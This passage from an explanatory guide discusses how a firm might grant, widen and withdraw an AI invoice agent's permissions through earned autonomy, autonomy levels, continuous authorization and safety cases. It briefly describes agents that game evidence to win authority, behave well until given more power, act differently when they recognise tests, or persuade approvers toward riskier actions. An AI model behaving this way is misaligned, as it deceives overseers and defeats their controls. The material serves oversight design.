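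A firm may respond to such interruptions by giving agents more access than they need. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa expect users to approve broad increases in authority to get their work done, and cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had excessive privileges. A limit that stops one task in five may therefore give less protection than a looser one that people keep switched on. The firm should record which legitimate tasks its limits block and which dangerous actions they prevent.

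### Three permissions compared

Suppose the clerk may pay invoices of up to $5,000, read the archive of past invoices and change a supplier's bank details after phoning the supplier. The table shows what each approach implies for an agent whose job is to pay the week's invoices. The human comparison uses the sufficient version of the test, comparing the agent with the clerk and adding no conditions.

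| Permission | Human comparison | What the task requires | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice of up to $5,000 | Yes | Yes, to a listed supplier with a matching purchase order | Yes, with a daily cap and a check every working morning |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No, but it may prepare a change for a person to confirm |
| Read all past invoices | Yes | No, only earlier ones from the same supplier | Only if it can't send information outside the firm |

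The agent may act alone on payments under all three approaches, but none of the conditions for doing so come from the human comparison. The disagreement over bank details is more serious.

Suppose the firm pays a supplier $4,000 a week, and the agent changes the supplier's account number because of a forged letter. If nobody notices until the supplier complains four weeks later, the firm has lost $16,000. The daily cap wouldn't have stopped the payments, and the morning check would have shown a familiar name and a normal amount. Software that compares the bank details on invoices with those on file would also miss the fraud, because the fraudster's invoices now match the file.

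Under the human-equivalence test, the agent may make the change because the clerk can. But the real safeguard is her phone call to the supplier, and a manager who gives the agent only her permission leaves out that check. The firm could let the agent enter the change but require a person to call the supplier, using a number from the old records, before it takes effect.

Limiting the agent to what its task requires wouldn't always prevent this fraud. If the head of accounts asked the agent to update the supplier records, changing bank details would be part of the task. The intersection rule would allow the change, because the clerk has the right to make it and the task calls for it. Only the question about consequences would still give the firm a reason to insist on the phone call.

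For the invoice archive, limiting access by task can be stricter than limiting it by consequence. An agent that can't send anything out of the firm could read every past invoice at fairly little risk, but it needs only a few of them to pay this week's. If it can't see the rest, it could miss an invoice that the firm has already paid under another supplier's name. The firm could have ordinary software search the archive and give the agent only a yes or no on whether the same invoice number and amount have appeared before. The agent would then catch most duplicates without seeing what other suppliers charge.

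## Widening access on evidence, and withdrawing it

The limits that suit the invoice agent in its first week may be needlessly tight a year later. The firm can start the agent with little freedom, give it more after a record of good work, and take some back when certain things go wrong. People often call this earned autonomy.

Firms already treat new employees this way. The invoice firm's new hire shows every payment to a supervisor for three months before making any alone. Shajari makes the same comparison, noting that new employees commonly start with supervised, limited or reversible work.

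Earned autonomy still differs from the human-equivalence test. Under the sufficient version of the test, the agent may pay $5,000 because the clerk may. Under earned autonomy, her permission is irrelevant, and the agent's limit could be lower or higher than hers. The equal-results version is closer to earned autonomy because it also requires evidence about the agent, but it takes its standard from a person's error rate. A firm using earned autonomy can instead base the standard on how much loss it can accept, without knowing how often people make mistakes.

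A firm also learns less from an agent's probation than from a new hire's, because the agent's developer can replace its model overnight. A higher limit applies to every copy of the agent at once, whereas a person's promotion covers only that person. The firm therefore has reason to make an agent's promotions narrower than a person's and easier to reverse.

### Levels of autonomy

Widening access in steps requires some definition of the steps. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user.

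| User's role | How the invoice agent would work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk pays the invoices and asks the agent to find a purchase order when she needs one. |
| Collaborator | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices between them, and she can take over its share at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for her advice. She can request changes but may not be able to take over. |
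| Approver | The agent contacts her only when it gets stuck or needs her approval for an important action. |
| Observer | The agent pays every invoice. She can read its log and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene. |

Feng and colleagues suggest a way to find out how much help an agent needs, though they don't say when it should move up a level or assume that more autonomy makes a better agent. A tester first lets the agent work alone, then gives it more help in each round until it reaches a required success rate. Suppose the firm requires 99%, and the agent handles 96% of trial invoices correctly alone but 99.5% when the clerk can reject its payments. This would support making the clerk an approver but not an observer.

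"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes "autonomy certificates". An outside body, such as a government institute, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment, and a change to any of these could void it. Renewal could be quick after a minor change. A firm could rely on the certificate as evidence that its agent asks for approval when it should, but would still need evidence that the agent pays the right suppliers.

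A single level for the whole agent is too coarse. The firm could let the agent read invoices and pay small ones on its own, require the clerk's approval for larger payments, and let it draft but not send emails to suppliers, since a sent email can't be taken back. The firm could then widen or narrow each permission based on the agent's record on that task. Shajari likewise prefers separate limits to a single trust score, because evidence that an agent analyses well doesn't show that it acts well on its own.

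### When the evidence no longer applies

A record can stop supporting a permission even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose the agent earned its limit on invoices in English, and the firm starts buying from Polish suppliers. The old results are still genuine, but they don't cover the new invoices. Shajari designed a system called Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization to narrow an agent's authority in cases like this. It has five inputs:

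- a ceiling, which is the most that the person or organisation behind the agent has authorised;
- the current state of the agent and its surroundings, including the model version;
- the evidence that is valid and applies to that state;
- the claims this evidence supports, such as "the agent matches invoices reliably";
- the organisation's policy on how much freedom those claims justify.

The decision rule combines them:

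*authority now = F(ceiling, state, evidence, claims, policy), and authority now ≤ ceiling*

*F* stands for rules that each organisation has to supply, so two firms with the same evidence can reach different answers. The output is a set of permissions with limits on things like amounts, autonomy and approvals. When the agent requests an action, the software checks the request against this set, then permits the action, denies it, holds it until some condition is met, or escalates it to a person. The software also gives the agent's authority a version number, which goes up whenever that authority changes, and rejects any action that carries an old number.

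Shajari tested a prototype on a simulated trading application. The agent could place orders of up to $10,000 on its own, under a ceiling of $30,000. When the market switched from normal to unfamiliar conditions, the software cut the limit to $1,000 and allowed the agent only to propose practice trades for a person to approve. It restored the original authority when normal conditions returned. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent could still place real orders of up to $5,000 in the unfamiliar conditions. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. After a cut, the software stopped a previously authorised order from reaching the simulated broker.

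These results come from 48 software tests in one application, and they show that the code follows its rules, not that the agent would lose less money. Someone had specified which changes mattered, so the software might not react to a change that nobody had thought of. Shajari tested only the loss and recovery of authority, not whether an agent that starts with little can safely earn more.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) deals more directly with widening. In its scheme, a user sets a ceiling on an agent's permissions when authorising it. Only a new grant from the user can raise that ceiling, however well the agent has performed. Below the ceiling, permissions can be narrowed without evidence but widened only with it. A change that narrows one permission and widens another counts as widening, so the invoice agent would need evidence to trade part of its payment limit for access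 to the payroll.

Shajari warns that the evidence requirement fails as a security control if the agent can manufacture the evidence. For example, if the firm raises the limit after 300 correct payments, an agent could reach that number by splitting one invoice into 300 small payments. Shajari would therefore let the agent ask for more authority but not decide whether it has earned it, and wants the evidence to come from sources the agent doesn't control, such as protected logs and hidden tests.

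### A grant for the invoice agent

The firm could write these ideas into a short grant. Suppose 32 of its 40 invoices on a typical day are for $500 or less, and the other eight are between $500 and $5,000.

| Term | What the firm decides |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may pay listed suppliers on working days if the purchase order, delivery note and bank details match. It may not change the supplier list or anyone's bank details. |
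| Starting limit | The clerk approves every payment. |
| Ceiling | $5,000 per payment without approval, and $20,000 a day for all copies together. |
| Evidence for paying up to $500 alone | 300 approved payments of that size, none to the wrong supplier. The agent misses at most two of 200 forged invoices. |
| Evidence for paying up to $5,000 alone | 300 approved payments of between $500 and $5,000, none to the wrong supplier. The agent misses at most two of 200 new forgeries. |
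| Who decides | The head of accounts may widen access up to the ceiling. Only the finance director may raise the ceiling. Anyone in accounts may narrow access. |
| Triggers for withdrawal | Two payments to wrong suppliers in a month; any attempt to act outside the scope; a missed morning check; a change to the model, instructions or tools. |
| Effect of a trigger | The clerk approves every payment until the head of accounts has reviewed the cause. |
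| Expiry | After six months, the clerk approves every payment unless the head of accounts renews the grant on recent evidence. |

The firm should count a payment as correct only after 30 days, because a supplier may take weeks to notice that money is missing. The clerk's approval isn't enough, since she might have approved a mistake. The agent could then earn the $500 limit in about six weeks. The $5,000 limit would take about 12 weeks, because larger invoices arrive less often.

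By the rule of three, 300 correct payments are too few to show that the agent matches the clerk. But the firm gets only eight larger invoices a day, so reaching 3,000 would take a year and a half. The firm relies on the daily cap and the morning check to make up for the weaker evidence.

The triggers are also a compromise between catching an unreliable agent quickly and avoiding false alarms. Suppose the agent pays all 800 of a month's invoices alone and misdirects one payment in 2,000, half the clerk's rate. If its mistakes are unrelated, it has about a 6% chance of making two in the same month, which sets off the trigger, and nearly a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in six months. An agent that misdirected one in 200 would have a 91% chance of setting off the trigger in its first month. After a false alarm, the clerk spends about two hours a day on approvals until the review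 is over, which the firm can probably accept.

Shajari suggests that an agent should usually lose authority more quickly than it gains it, and that a waiting period can keep the agent from moving back and forth between levels. In the firm's grant, one employee can narrow the agent's access in a minute, while widening it takes weeks.

### What a good record leaves open

A good record on small tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will handle large ones. An agent may handle a $90 stationery bill perfectly and then mishandle a $4,000 building invoice with staged payments and a disputed item. Fraudsters also have more reason to attack an agent with a higher limit. The firm can partly address this problem by collecting evidence on payments of the size it wants to allow, while the clerk still approves each one.

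This works less well if the evidence comes from a simulation. Shajari points out that success in practice trading doesn't fully show how an agent would handle real shortages of buyers or losses it can't reverse. A simulated bank might likewise never time out halfway through a payment. Shajari suggests following a successful simulation with a small amount of closely monitored real work, rather than with everything the ceiling allows.

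A new model version is a harder problem. If the developer updates the model every two months and the firm restarts its count each time, the agent will never reach the $5,000 limit. Shajari applies the same reasoning to agents that change themselves, for example by saving new skills or rewriting their own instructions.

If the developer allows it, the firm could keep using the old version while it tests the new one. If the new version does as well as the old one on recent invoices and a new set of forgeries, the head of accounts could restore the previous limit within days. These tests are weaker evidence than three months of real payments, but they make frequent updates manageable. The firm's contract should also require the developer to announce updates, since the firm can't act on the trigger if it doesn't know the model has changed.

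The most troubling possibility is that an agent behaves well only until it has more power. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 79% chance that its agent is reliable, a 20% chance that it is careless, and a 1% chance that it would behave perfectly at a lower limit and then misuse a higher one. A long clean record nearly rules out carelessness, but a reliable agent and a treacherous one would both produce such a record. With carelessness nearly ruled out, the chance of treachery rises slightly, from 1% to about 1.25%.

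An agent may act differently when it recognises a test, even if it has no secret plan, and Claude Opus 4 seems to have acted differently for this reason in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Shajari acknowledges that authentic, current evidence can still overstate how well an agent will behave in real use, and that the formal model doesn't cover this. Feng and colleagues raise the related concern that an agent with goals contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

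One reply is to examine the agent's reasoning as well as its results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning than if it omits it. OpenAI tests how reliably its monitors can detect such behaviour. Monitoring the reasoning could help the firm tell a reliable agent from one that is waiting for a higher limit, but only if the written reasoning reflects what the agent will do.

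The better protection is to assume the record could be misleading. If the firm can survive the worst the agent could do at the ceiling, it doesn't have to be certain of the agent's motives. This is a strong argument for a ceiling that good performance can't raise. Some permissions, such as changing suppliers' bank details without a phone call, should stay above it.

### Taking access back

Withdrawing an agent's access is harder than writing a withdrawal condition into the grant. A year after the agent starts paying invoices, the clerk may have other duties, and there may be nobody with two free hours a day to approve payments. The head of accounts would then have a strong reason to dismiss a withdrawal trigger as a false alarm.

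An expiry date helps because the agent loses access, rather than keeping it, if a busy manager does nothing. But renewal can become a formality too, so the head of accounts should have to record the error count and the latest test results each time. The firm could also have the clerk process the invoices herself one day a month, to make sure she still can.

This solution doesn't suit the larger company, which lacks the staff to approve every payment and so would never let the grant lapse. It needs ways to withdraw access in smaller steps that it could carry out, such as returning to the previous model version or having a person approve only payments to new suppliers.

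AI developers sometimes withdraw access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and let some of its staff use. The staff saw failures that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access. It then built new tests from those failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and let users see and control more of what the model did. After making these changes, it restored limited access. Because the use had been internal and limited, the pause was probably less disruptive for OpenAI than it would be for a company whose customers depended on the model.

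### Safety cases

The most demanding way to justify wider access is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer states what the system must achieve to count as safe, argues that it does, presents the evidence, and specifies the conditions under which the argument holds.

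For the invoice agent, one claim might be that a fraudster can't take more than $20,000 before the next check. The argument is that software limits all copies of the agent to a combined $20,000 a day and that the head of accounts checks the payments every working morning. The evidence might be a test in which the software refused payments over the limit, and a record of completed checks.

A reviewer then looks for ways the claim could be false. If the agent also worked at weekends, it could pay out $60,000 between Friday's check and Monday's. The claim holds only because the firm's grant forbids weekend payments, so the firm needs evidence that the software enforces this rule. The reviewer should also ask whether the head of accounts would recognise a fraudulent payment in the list. The firm could test this by adding a few fake entries.

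A clean record might never have revealed the weekend problem, because no fraudster had yet exploited it. Writing a safety case makes the firm consider failures that haven't happened, but the writer and the reviewer may both overlook the same failure.

OpenAI has proposed using safety cases while it trains its most advanced models. Its immediate concern is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A model with tools can cause harm during this practice, before any customer has used it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The company's initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

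OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A more capable model can behave in new and complex ways, so evidence about the previous model may not apply to it.

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains broader access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

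This is earned autonomy on a large scale, but the company largely judges its own work. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates would give more power to an outside body, which would run its own tests and could refuse to certify an agent.

The invoice firm can't use OpenAI's safety case, because OpenAI hasn't examined the firm's supplier list or payment software. For 40 invoices a day, the firm might need only a two-page argument and an accountant who spends an afternoon trying to refute it. A single fault could ruin the larger company, so it has good reason to pay outsiders to look for flaws.
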